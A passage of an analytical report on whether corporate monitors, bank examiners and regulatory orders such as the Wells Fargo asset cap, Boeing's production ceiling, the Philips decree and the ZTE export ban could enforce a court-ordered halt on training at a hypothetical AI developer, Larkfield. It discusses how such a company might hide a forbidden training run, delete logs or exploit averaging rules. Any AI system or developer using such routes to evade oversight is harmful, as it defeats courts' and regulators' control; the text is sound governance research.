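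The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has moved in the same direction. In 2025, it announced that it would merge its divisions for large and smaller banks, and in October it and the FDIC proposed a rule to limit findings mostly to material financial risks. Bloomberg reports that in December the OCC removed part of a penalty against Citigroup, which had been working for years to repair its risk management.

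Defenders of these changes can cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners wrote many findings about computer security and only one about interest rates. But if examiners were enforcing a halt, the new standard would exclude some of the most important warnings. A missing log or a shared administrator password may never cause financial harm, but either could hide a forbidden run. Larkfield's order would have to make such weaknesses violations in their own right.

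Other changes address the slow decisions. After Starling's findings, the Fed began requiring monthly reports of unresolved concerns, sent directly to senior officials, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 6 October 2026, Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, replacing a structure based on the twelve regional Fed banks. She said the Fed's many committees had become a source of "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Examiners will keep their present locations and banks, as Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) explains, so the plan changes who decides more than how examiners work on site.

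It is too early to tell whether one accountable leader will act faster than a committee, and much depends on what that leader wants. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites people who said supervisors had sidelined some examiners, or taken them off the job, after banks complained to Bowman. Bowman says she wants examinations to be fairer and better at spotting risk. But if those accounts are right, examiners at large banks have a new reason to stay quiet, regardless of whom they now report to. Larkfield would certainly complain about a strict inspector, so the order should let only the court remove an inspector, after hearing the inspector's side.

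### Which failures would carry over to a halt

Some of what went wrong at these banks would matter less at Larkfield, because checking whether a large job ran without approval is simpler than predicting how depositors will behave.

The fear of acting without certainty would carry over, and a court can reduce it by deciding in advance how much certainty an inspector needs. Suppose that wrongly suspending a legitimate job costs *F*, and that letting a forbidden one continue costs *M*. If *r* is the probability that the job is forbidden, suspending it is worthwhile when

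*r* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless suspension costs $1 million and a missed run does $1 billion of harm, the inspector should suspend a job when the probability of a breach is only about 0.1%. But the blame an inspector expects may not match those harms. Someone who expects nine times as much blame for a false alarm as for a missed breach will wait until they are 90% sure. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners seem to have been in roughly that position. A judge could change the balance by protecting inspectors who suspend a job in good faith and requiring them to justify in writing any decision to let a suspicious one run. Suspensions would need some limit, because at 0.1% an inspector might suspend nearly every large job, and Larkfield would be right to object if it lost its permitted business.

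The need for several offices to agree would also carry over, unless the order named one person who could act alone and a deputy to act in that person's absence. The other offices could review the decision after the chips had stopped.

None of this shows that resident examiners usually fail. The law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, which is why the Federal Reserve OIG produced its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). No law requires a similar study when a bank changes course after an examiner's warning and stays open. If examiners met 100 dangerous situations and stopped 95 of them, the public would read five reports about slow, deferential supervisors. It would read the same five reports if examiners had met only five dangerous situations and stopped none.

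## Statistical studies of monitored companies and inspected banks

Statistical studies try to estimate what a company would have done without a supervisor by comparing supervised companies with similar ones that had less supervision or none. There are few such studies of monitors. The Justice Department signed its first two deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies in 1993 but kept no central list of them until 2009, so Larence's team had to compile one from the department's files, academic papers, websites and press releases. The team counted 152 agreements, and the annual number rose from four in fiscal year 2003 to 38 in 2007. The department agreed to develop measures of whether the agreements worked. Gallo and colleagues published the first large-sample evidence on monitors in an academic journal in 2023.

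### Comparing monitored companies with unmonitored ones

The article studies 193 agreements signed from 2001 to 2019, comparing the 59 that required a monitor with the 134 that did not. Companies in both groups had admitted serious misconduct, and most had promised to pay penalties and improve their compliance programmes. The monitored group excludes Siemens and Volkswagen, because their monitors came with guilty pleas.

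To measure later misconduct, Gallo and colleagues used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies that the nonprofit Good Jobs First maintains. It listed 8,820 violations by these companies between 2000 and 2019. More than 60% were breaches of employment or environmental laws, such as those on wages, workplace safety or pollution. Only about 2% involved bribing foreign officials, although that offence had led to 27 of the 59 monitorships. The average company had 46 violations and the median company had 20. The researchers left out the coal company Alpha Natural Resources because it had 3,840 violations.

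Their method is called difference-in-differences. It starts by measuring how much each group's violations changed between the years before the agreement and the years under it. It then subtracts the unmonitored group's change from the monitored group's:

effect = (monitored during − monitored before) − (unmonitored during − unmonitored before).

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a stricter labour law, cancels out in the subtraction. The researchers also adjusted for each company's usual number of violations, size, debts and profitability. They used logarithms of the violation counts, so the results are percentages, which are only approximate for companies with few violations.

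In the simplest version, unmonitored companies had about 12% more violations under their agreements than before, and monitored companies had about 14% fewer. Monitored companies therefore had about 23% fewer violations than if they had followed the unmonitored group's trend (0.86 / 1.12 = 0.77). A sizeable part of this gap comes from the rise among unmonitored companies, which could be due to chance. Gallo and colleagues repeated the calculation eight times, each time allowing for a different requirement in the agreements, such as changes to the board. The reduction ranged from 18% to 25%.

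The table gives the results of the simplest version for three periods. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

| Period | Monitored companies' violations relative to the comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| After the offence ended, before the agreement | 6% fewer | 20% fewer to 11% more |
| While the agreement was in force | 23% fewer | 37% fewer to 6% fewer |
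| After the agreement ended | 9% fewer | 26% fewer to 12% more |

Gallo and colleagues conclude that companies return to their earlier level of violations once the monitor leaves. The central estimates fit this reasonably well, since most of the reduction disappears. But the range for the final period is wide enough to include a lasting reduction as large as the one under the monitor, so the failure to find a lasting effect doesn't show that there is none.

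The article also converts the percentages into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which makes the effect sound larger than it probably was. It gets that figure by applying the percentages to the 46 violations an average company had over twenty years, but the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At that rate, a company would have about six violations in 31 months, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

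### Whether the monitors caused the fall

Prosecutors tended to choose the worst offenders for monitoring, which makes monitored and unmonitored companies harder to compare. A company in the top tenth for penalties was 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get a monitor than one in the bottom tenth, and a company that reported its own offence was about 20 points less likely to get one than a company that didn't. Agreements with monitors also included more reforms of other kinds. For example, 78% required changes to the board, compared with 40% of agreements without monitors, so new directors could have caused some of the improvement.

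Chance played some part in which companies got a monitor, and this makes the comparison with unmonitored companies more reliable. A company's size, debts and profits did not predict whether it would get one. Gallo and colleagues argue that the choice depended partly on which administration was in office and which prosecutors had the case. They also matched monitored companies with more similar unmonitored ones in several ways.

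| How they matched the companies | Fewer violations under the monitor |
|---|---|
| No matching | 18–25% |
| Sorting companies into broad groups by size, penalty, board independence, self-reporting and required board changes | 23–25% |
| Giving more weight to unmonitored companies that resembled the monitored ones | 25–32% |
| Comparing the wording of the reforms in their agreements | 18–19% |

Matching by wording is probably the most relevant test, because it compares companies that had promised to do similar things. It scores how closely the compliance requirements in two agreements overlap, leaving out the passages about the monitor. It also has the weakest results. If monitors made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

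The results for the broad groups give another reason for doubt. In the simplest version of that comparison, monitored companies had about 25% fewer violations under the monitor, but they already had about 17% fewer between the end of the offence and the agreement. The 17% gap is only weakly significant, and it disappears when the researchers use weighting instead. If it is real, much of the improvement came before the monitor, as it did at Siemens.

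Some differences between companies, such as how frightened the directors were, don't appear in any dataset. Gallo and colleagues calculated that these hidden differences would have to influence the result at least twice as strongly as the measured ones to explain it away completely, and up to 32 times as strongly under other assumptions. This is reassuring, but it relies on the measured differences being a fair guide to the hidden ones.

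To study how monitors work, Gallo and colleagues also scored how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on calls with investors. The scores of monitored companies rose by 24–28% relative to the comparison group while the monitor was there. The researchers say that the improvement then faded, but their estimates for the period after the monitor left are slightly higher than those for the monitorship itself. The later estimates are no longer statistically significant only because they are less precise. Another test is supposed to show that monitors reduce violations by changing these attitudes, but the coefficient for that route is positive, which would ordinarily mean more violations. The evidence on how monitors reduce violations is therefore much weaker than the evidence that violations fell.

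Experienced monitors and longer monitorships were associated with more lasting improvements in executives' language, but only at the 10% significance level. Neither was associated with significantly fewer violations, though the sample was small and a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. A court choosing Larkfield's monitor has some reason to prefer an experienced one, but these results don't show that an experienced monitor would catch more forbidden training runs.

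Even so, every version of the comparison shows a reduction, and it is hard to think of one other explanation that would account for every result. Monitors probably reduce recorded violations somewhat while they are present, though they may not reduce actual violations by the same amount.

### Recorded and actual violations

The researchers counted penalties in Violation Tracker, which lists violations that an agency discovered and punished. A company can have fewer penalties because it behaves better or because regulators catch it less often. Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy teaches, summarized an earlier draft as finding a lower likelihood of further illegal conduct, which penalty counts alone don't establish.

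The number of recorded violations equals the number of actual violations multiplied by the share that regulators detect and punish. A 23% fall in recorded violations can therefore result from a change in the number of actual violations, in the share detected and punished, or in both.

| Change in the share detected | Change in actual violations |
|---|---|
| Falls by 23% | None |
| Stays the same | Falls by 23% |
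| Rises by half | Falls by 49% |

The share might rise because the monitor finds misconduct and tells the government, in which case the study understates how much monitors help. The share might fall because regulators assume the monitor is already watching the company and turn their attention elsewhere.

Gallo and colleagues looked for signs that regulators were becoming less vigilant. They first checked whether companies with monitors were less likely to face lawsuits or action by other agencies over the original offence, and found that 92% of monitored companies faced them, compared with 87% of the others. This is weak evidence about regulators' later vigilance, because the lawsuits concerned old misconduct.

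Their other check is more useful. They counted Environmental Protection Agency inspections and found no significant difference between the groups while the monitor was there. But among companies that the agency inspected at least once during the study, those with monitors received about 23% fewer inspections than expected, a drop similar to the fall in violations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% fewer to 6% more. However, inspections remained about 20% lower after the monitor left, while recorded violations mostly returned to their earlier level. If fewer inspections had caused the fall in violations, both should have risen again together. So the check doesn't rule out that regulators relaxed, but it gives that theory little support.

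Delays in punishment are a more serious problem, because the database does not give the year a company broke the law. In *Crime and Punishment*, a study of companies after criminal settlements, Shirley (2023) estimated from other records that two to four years usually pass between the end of the misconduct and the penalty. She therefore assumed that each violation happened two years before the case closed.

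Suppose a monitor arrives in January 2010 and leaves in July 2012, and penalties come three years after the misconduct. The penalties recorded during the monitorship would then be for conduct from 2007 to mid-2009, before the monitor arrived. A crime committed in 2011, during the monitorship, would appear in the records in 2014 and look like a relapse after the monitor left. This could reverse the central finding, because the low count during the monitorship would partly reflect the company's earlier behaviour, and the higher count afterwards would partly reflect misconduct the monitor missed.

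It is unclear how much this affects the results. Shirley based her estimate on criminal prosecutions, accounting cases and restated accounts, which tend to be complicated. Fines for unsafe workplaces or unpaid wages, which make up a large part of the data, may come faster. A new study could reduce the uncertainty by using only violations with known dates.

Another puzzle is that almost half of the monitors were appointed because of foreign bribery, but most of the recorded violations concerned employees or the environment. When Gallo and colleagues excluded violations of the type that had led to the agreement, the results hardly changed. Perhaps a bribery monitor makes managers more careful about everything. But it would be strange if the effect on factory safety were as large as the effect on bribery, and the study has too few bribery cases to measure that effect precisely. Larkfield's judge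 would want to know how well a monitor prevents what the order specifically forbids, and the study provides hardly any evidence on that.

### Cost and innovation

Companies seldom publish what they pay their monitors. Gallo and colleagues estimated from press reports and conversations with lawyers that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including the monitor's team. One reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own pay accounts for about $8 million to $11 million of the average, assuming full-time work for 31 months at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour.

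The total comes to about 2% of the average company's net income. This seems to compare the cost of the whole monitorship with one year's profit, so the yearly cost would be below 1%. Larkfield might have no profit, and its bill could be higher because it would need engineers who can watch its chips at night. But even $130 million would be small next to the $20 billion that a secret run was worth in the earlier example, so cost alone is a poor reason to choose a weak monitor for a halt.

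The indirect cost may be larger. During the monitorship, monitored companies spent less on research and development than the comparison group, by about 1.1% of their total assets. Afterwards, they applied for fewer patents. The article gives the difference as 43 patents, but its coefficient implies a fall of 43%, so "43 patents" may be an error. The stock-market value of the new patents fell by 56% relative to the comparison group. Gallo and colleagues suggest that monitors make companies more cautious, which leads managers to choose safer projects and may explain why they lose interest in compliance after the monitor leaves.

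All these results are significant only at the 10% level, and patents are a crude measure of innovation. A company that has just paid a large penalty may also cut its research budget for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The companies in the comparison group had paid penalties too, but generally smaller ones.

For Larkfield, the relevant risk is that engineers would do less permitted work, such as making the existing chatbot cheaper to run or finding flaws in it. They might avoid a harmless experiment because they don't want to explain it to an inspector. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring the monitor to answer quickly when engineers ask whether something is allowed, and to publish the answers inside the company so that others can rely on them.

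### Repeat offending and company performance after an agreement

Other researchers have compared agreements as a whole with guilty pleas or prosecutions. Their results are less direct evidence about monitors, because most agreements don't include one and some guilty pleas do. But they help show whether a company still under threat of prosecution behaves better than one that has already been punished.

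Shirley collected 212 settlements that American listed companies reached with prosecutors between 2001 and 2018, some through deferred or non-prosecution agreements and others through guilty pleas. She compared companies' behaviour before and after their first settlement. Those with agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts. She found no similar improvement among companies that had pleaded guilty. But companies with agreements became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

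The direction of the result therefore depends on what counts as an offence. Agreements may lead managers to focus on the crimes prosecutors care about and let ordinary regulatory compliance slip. Or prosecutors may not want to charge a company they have just reformed, which would reduce prosecutions without reducing crime. Shirley notes that prosecutors don't publish how they choose between the two kinds of settlement, so hidden differences between the companies could also explain her results.

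Among companies that had committed financial crimes, she found that those that pleaded guilty were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls afterwards than those that made agreements. This is consistent with required reforms doing some good, because a company that doesn't have to build a compliance programme may leave the old faults in place.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argues that these agreements fail. Its report *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) lists companies that signed one and then broke the law again, often receiving another agreement. These cases are good evidence that the threat of prosecution can lose its force. If Larkfield's managers had seen several competitors breach their agreements and merely sign new ones, they would reasonably take the government's warnings less seriously.

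But a list of repeat offenders can't show how often the agreements fail, because it leaves out the companies that stayed out of trouble. In Shirley's sample, 22 companies had more than one settlement, and her numbers imply about 184 companies in total, so roughly 12% came back. JPMorgan came back three times. This percentage is hard to judge because companies that settled in 2017 had little time to offend again before the data ended, and a bank with 200,000 employees has more opportunities to break the law than a small manufacturer. The percentage also doesn't show how many companies would have offended again after a conviction.

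The effects on business are also disputed. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, compared 109 companies that had such agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. After one year, shareholders of the companies with agreements had earned 15.5 percentage points less, relative to the market, than shareholders of the prosecuted companies. After three years, the difference was 21.4 points. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower over the three years, and employee growth was 11 points lower.

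Prosecutors offer these agreements partly to spare employees and investors, and De Franco and colleagues take the results as evidence against that justification. But their paper was a preliminary draft. Prosecutors also probably offered agreements to the companies they thought a conviction would hurt most, so those companies may have been more fragile from the start. The companies may also have been earning money from the misconduct, in which case lower sales could partly mean that the reforms worked. The study doesn't separate agreements with monitors from those without, so it can't show whether Larkfield would lose customers because of a monitor.

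Investors and auditors seem to trust companies more when they have monitors. Shirley reports that Files and colleagues (2022) found lower audit fees and more credible financial reports at monitored companies. An auditor who charges less presumably expects fewer problems. Such trust could be valuable during a halt, when rivals and foreign governments would want assurance that Larkfield had stopped. But auditors can be wrong about a company and have no particular skill at finding hidden computing, so their confidence would be a poor substitute for chip records.

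### When bank inspections decrease or increase

The effects of supervision are easier to isolate in studies of banks than in studies of monitors, because bank supervision sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to how the bank is behaving.

The clearest example comes from savings banks in the American South. In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised them moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, so the district had far fewer examinations until the office hired and trained replacements. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) treated the move as a natural experiment because it changed supervision for some banks but not others, much as a researcher might have done. The savings banks in the district made riskier loans and grew faster than others. More of them later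 failed, and their failures cost more. Oil prices collapsed a few years after the move, which hurt the same region, so some would have failed anyway.

Larkfield might react similarly if its monitor resigned and the replacement took months to arrive. The savings banks' managers could take more chances without planning ahead, because nobody was checking. A secret training run would take more planning, but a company that had prepared one could start it the day the inspectors left.

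Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the effects of extra supervision in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve's records of working hours show that its supervisors spend extra time on the five or so largest banks in each of its twelve districts. A bank of a given size can be among the largest in one district and average in another, so the researchers compared banks that were similar in size and business but ranked differently in their districts. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and less volatile earnings, and they were less affected when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

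This is encouraging about the cost of supervision, but it is in tension with the fall in innovation at monitored companies. One reason for the difference may be that bank examinations are routine, whereas a monitor arrives after a scandal and a large penalty. Another may be that safer lending costs a bank little over a full business cycle. A halt, by contrast, would cost Larkfield a great deal, however its inspectors behaved.

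In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues (2021) compared Italian banks that the central bank inspected with similar banks that it did not. The central bank's selection process was partly unpredictable, which made the comparison possible. After an inspection, banks reported more bad loans, which suggests that they had been hiding losses. They also cut lending to weak companies and later lent more to productive ones. Similarly, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Diana Bonfim and colleagues (2023) found that inspected banks in Portugal became about 20% less likely to keep refinancing "zombie" companies, which survive only because their banks don't want to admit a loss.

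These European results are more direct evidence about detection than anything in the monitor studies. The inspectors read individual loan files and found problems that the banks' own reports had concealed. A team at Larkfield could likewise compare individual jobs run on the chips with the company's summary of them.

The banks are an imperfect comparison for Larkfield, though. Lending to a struggling company is usually legal, and the banks only had to do less of it, whereas Larkfield would have to avoid the forbidden work entirely. A bad loan also stays on the books for years, so an inspector who arrives late can still find it, but a training run can finish between two visits and the company can delete the logs.

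### How far a quarter is from none

On the most hopeful reading, a temporary effect may be enough. A monitor meant to reform a company has failed if the company goes back to its old ways after three years, but Larkfield's monitor would stay for as long as the halt lasted. That would cost about $12 million to $19 million a year, based on the average in Gallo and colleagues' estimates, and a government could require a large AI company to pay it indefinitely. Nobody knows whether the effect would last that long. The average monitorship in the study was under three years, and the risk of capture could grow over a longer stay.

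The size of the effect is a bigger problem. Suppose that an unsupervised Larkfield would start a forbidden run at unpredictable times, on average *a* times a year, and that a monitor prevents a share *s* of them. The probability of getting through *T* years with no forbidden run is

exp(−*aT*(1 − *s*)).

If Larkfield would start an average of one run every two years without a monitor, its chance of three clean years is about 22%. A monitor who prevents a quarter of the runs raises that chance to only about 32%. To raise it to 95%, the monitor would have to prevent about 97% of the runs.

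A monitor designed for a halt might do much better than the average one in these studies. Companies are fined over wages, safety and pollution at hundreds of sites that a monitor may never visit, while a large training run needs thousands of chips in a few places. Larkfield's monitor could also hold one of the two keys needed to start a large job, whereas none of the usual monitors could veto a wage payment or a discharge into a river. Small experiments by an AI agent are more like the scattered violations in the database, and a monitor's effect on them may be closer to a reduction of a quarter.

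The incentives could also make the results worse. Few of the companies in the database stood to gain billions of dollars from one more violation, as Larkfield might. The companies could also continue their main business, so managers who obeyed the monitor could still expect promotions and bonuses. Researchers at a halted company might see no future there unless the halt ended.

Counting violations also hides how serious each one is. A late safety report that draws a small fine counts the same as a fraud that costs investors billions. Gallo and colleagues found no evidence that the average penalty per violation was lower after a monitor had left. If Larkfield's monitor prevented fifty minor breaches of the logging rules but missed one completed training run, the count would look excellent even though the company had the model.

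## Orders to stop or to stop growing

Regulators sometimes bar a company from part of its business but leave its managers in charge. These orders resemble a halt more closely than compliance reform does, because the company wants to do what the order forbids, and outsiders can often tell by counting whether it has done so. American authorities have stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing, limited how many 737 MAX airliners Boeing can build, barred a Philips subsidiary from making most of its breathing machines at several plants, and cut off the Chinese manufacturer ZTE from American parts.

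### A size limit for Wells Fargo

In 2016, the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and further scandals followed. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it managed its risks better. According to the Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, but would replace four directors.

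The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) sets the limit with a formula. If *A*ₜ is the bank's average total assets in quarter *t*, then at the end of each quarter

(*A*ₜ + *A*ₜ₋₁) / 2 ≤ total assets on 31 December 2017,

or about $1.95 trillion. The figures come from a report the bank already filed every quarter, so the Fed didn't need a new way of measuring. They cover the whole group, so the bank could not make room by moving loans to a subsidiary.

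The averaging mattered when the pandemic began. Business customers drew more than $80 billion from their credit lines in March 2020, and nervous savers deposited more cash. Wells Fargo's *1Q20 Quarterly Supplement* (2020) shows that the bank had $1.981 trillion of assets at the end of that month, $29 billion over the limit, but complied because its two-quarter average was $1.943 trillion. Averaging is reasonable for a bank, which can't choose when its customers borrow, but it would be a serious mistake in an order to halt. Suppose a judge let Larkfield use an average of 10²³ operations a day for permitted repairs to its models, measured over two quarters. Larkfield could use the whole allowance in an 18-day burst at 10²⁴ operations a day, which is nearly a fifth of the large training run in the earlier examples. The limit would have to apply to each job and each model.

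Wells Fargo worked hard to stay within its asset cap. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes daily virtual "war rooms" during the pandemic. The bank also cut its short-term borrowing and sold assets, including loans that helped companies such as Walmart pay their suppliers, according to International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring*. The Fed never announced a breach in the seven years the cap lasted. The pandemic is the best evidence of compliance, because the bank badly wanted to grow at the time. The cap was easier to obey at other times. About five years in, the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said it was "not a material limitation" just then because of weak loan demand and the trend in deposits, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

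The Fed relaxed the cap once. Wells Fargo had said publicly that it could arrange only $10 billion of the government's emergency loans to small businesses before reaching the cap. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order*, issued in April 2020, let the bank exclude those loans from the calculation but required it to give its processing fees to the Treasury or to a charity supporting small businesses. A judge could treat urgent repairs at Larkfield the same way, by letting the company retrain a model to remove a dangerous flaw and confiscating anything it earned from the improvement. Larkfield would then have less reason to describe ordinary development as an emergency.

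### What it took to lift the cap

To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to submit plans to improve board oversight and risk management, get the Fed to approve them, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts. The bank hired the experts, but the Fed had to accept them and approve the scope of their work. The original order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for this review, but the bank didn't send the Fed the decisive one until 2024.

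Wells Fargo executives had expected to finish the repairs by the end of 2018, according to Banking Dive, but they kept finding new problems. Levitt describes a branch manager who looked into a customer's complaint and found a closet full of deposit bags, left unopened because the bank had no adequate system for processing them promptly. The bank hired thousands of people to check for similar gaps, and internal panels scored each repair from 1 to 100. The bank and the Fed also spent months agreeing on what the order meant by "adopt and implement".

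So the same managers, under the same order, obeyed a numerical limit almost immediately but took seven years to satisfy the Fed that they had reformed. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for using supervisors to enforce a halt. A ban on large training runs is much more like the limit than the reforms, and Larkfield could obey it without first fixing its culture. But the comparison only supports using supervisors to enforce the parts of a halt that they can count. Whether an AI agent's work is research could cause as many arguments as the phrase "adopt and implement" did.

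Delay also hurt Wells Fargo and not the Fed, because the cap stayed until the Fed removed it. HSBC's agreement with prosecutors, by contrast, expired on a fixed date even though its monitor still had concerns. Senator Warren had obtained a public promise that the Fed's full board would vote before releasing Wells Fargo. Staff in San Francisco and Washington recommended release, and the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect on 30 May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had relied on its own assessment as well as the outside reviews. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the remaining requirements in March 2026, after another outside review of whether the improvements worked.

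Warren opposed releasing the bank and counted five times in ten years that it had violated money-laundering rules. In *Wells shed its asset cap*, Campbell quotes the consultant Karen Petrou, who argued that if the bank kept failing to comply, supervisors should have increased the penalty to make it act faster. The order did allow tighter limits if progress was poor. When an order halts work, though, a long duration isn't a sign of failure, because the order is meant to prevent that work for as long as it lasts.

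### What the cap cost, and what it left free

Estimates of the bank's lost profit rose from $4 billion in 2020 to $36 billion by early 2025, and The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box* gives a later figure of $39 billion. These estimates assume that the bank would have grown about as fast as its competitors without the cap. Other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% over the period, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. But a bank recovering from a scandal might have lost customers anyway, so the true loss could be well below $36 billion. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, estimated the loss another way, at 2.2% of all bank deposits.

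Even half of $36 billion would be hundreds of times the average cost of a corporate monitor. Nearly all of the bank's cost is income it lost because of the prohibition, so a government that chose monitors for Larkfield to save the company money would save only a small part of that cost.

The cap limited the bank's size but not what it did within that size. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that in 2018 the bank's assets shrank by $56 billion while their average riskiness, on the regulators' scale, rose from 64.6% to 65.8%. The change was small, and the total risk fell, but it illustrates how a company can get more out of a fixed quantity. Larkfield's engineers could do the same under a limit on computing by finding more efficient training methods.

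### Boeing's monthly ceiling

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar aircraft within hours. On 24 January, the FAA (2024) announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX or open new assembly lines until the agency was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. It also promised more inspectors in all of Boeing's factories.

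The FAA did not at first specify a monthly production limit, as Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding* noted. The limit became 38 aircraft a month, the rate Boeing had planned to reach by the end of 2023. The schedule Boeing gave its suppliers called for 42 a month by February 2024 and 57.7 by October 2025.

For more than a year, the ceiling of 38 aircraft a month had little effect on Boeing's output, which fluctuated between the teens and the low thirties, according to Quartz. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA will not allow Boeing to boost 737 MAX production yet* reports that Boeing had not asked for relief from the ceiling in 2024. Boeing was fixing its factories, and its machinists went on strike for seven weeks that autumn. When a company cannot reach a limit anyway, its compliance is not evidence that the limit works. Similarly, if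 Larkfield were short of working chips or had lost its best engineers, a year without a forbidden run would be weak evidence that its monitor was effective.

Boeing got back to building about 38 planes a month only in mid-2025. The FAA refused to raise the production ceiling that June, then allowed 42 a month in October after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines in person, as Fortune (2025) reports. It had tied the increase to a quality standard rather than a date.

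The FAA also controlled what left the factory. An airline can't fly a new aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, and Aviación al Día (2025) explains that the FAA was inspecting every new 737 MAX before issuing one, a job it had previously delegated in part to Boeing. If Boeing had disobeyed the FAA and secretly built ten extra aircraft, it would still have needed the agency to certify each one. A judge could require a similar certificate before Larkfield released any new model. This would help control models meant for customers, but not those Larkfield used only inside the company, for example to design their successors.

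### A ban on making Philips machines

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes machines that help people breathe during sleep. In June 2021, it recalled machines containing foam that could break down into particles and chemicals that patients might inhale. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors later found problems in the company's manufacturing and reporting, and in April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree.

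According to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*, the decree bars Philips Respironics from making or distributing devices at its plants in Pennsylvania and California, with listed exceptions. The company can resume only after it finishes repairing, replacing or refunding the recalled machines, complies with the manufacturing and reporting rules, and receives written notice from the FDA. In practice, according to Medtrade's *The Philips Respironics Consent Decree* (2024), the decree stops production of most sleep and respiratory devices at three Pennsylvania sites.

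Under the decree, an outside quality expert inspects the plants and certifies to the FDA that they comply. An outside testing expert, whom Philips had to hire within ten days, checks whether its tests of the replacement foam are adequate. Another outside expert inspects the subsidiary's other plants. None of them can restart production, so an expert who was too lenient would still have to convince the FDA. The decree also names Roy Jakobs, the parent company's chief executive, as a defendant. Larkfield's judge could likewise bind its chief executive by name.

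The exceptions protect patients by letting the subsidiary sell replacement parts and some machines that the FDA considers medically necessary. Philips (2024) reports that the subsidiary must surrender profits on some American sales until it complies. Larkfield's customers could similarly keep using the existing chatbot while the ban on training continued.

Philips set aside €363 million for repairs, unsaleable stock and contracts. The decree also barred it from selling new sleep machines in the United States indefinitely, but it had mostly stopped selling them there after the recall, so the decree largely made an existing halt binding. The negotiations lasted from July 2022 to April 2024. An AI developer that was still training could finish several models in that time, so a judge would need to issue a temporary order on the first day.

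### ZTE's monitor and the ban on American parts

ZTE makes phones and network equipment. In March 2017, it pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. Its employees had deleted records of the sales and misled the company's own lawyers. ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion and three years of probation, and a federal judge in Texas, Ed Kinkeade, appointed a monitor. The Commerce Department also held back a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, which it could activate if the company broke the agreement.

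ZTE had assured the department in writing that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. When the department asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent reprimands when it said it had, and had paid nearly all of those employees their full bonuses. It made one of its false statements before the monitor arrived and repeated the claim afterwards. Nothing public suggests that the monitor uncovered the lie, but his main subject was export controls, so he may not have been looking for it.

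The department activated the ban in April 2018. ZTE relied on American companies for perhaps a quarter of its components, including Qualcomm's chips, and for Google's phone software. Within four weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then said that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business.

In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team for ten years. ZTE pays the team, but the Commerce Department chooses its members and they report to the department. The department lifted the ban in July but kept the power to impose a new one during the same ten years. Kinkeade separately extended his monitor's term to March 2022, which brought the probation to five years, the longest that federal law allows for a felony. A halt that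 depended on a company's probation would therefore expire within five years, even if it were still dangerous to resume the work.

### Whether cutting off supplies did more than watching

The ban on American sales to ZTE led the company to replace its leaders within weeks, which a year of monitoring had not done. Neither the monitor nor the judge had to find the people responsible, because American suppliers enforced the ban. Each supplier risked prosecution if it kept selling to ZTE, and probably cared more about that than about losing one customer. A regulator can often put pressure on the companies a developer does business with more easily than it can watch the developer itself.

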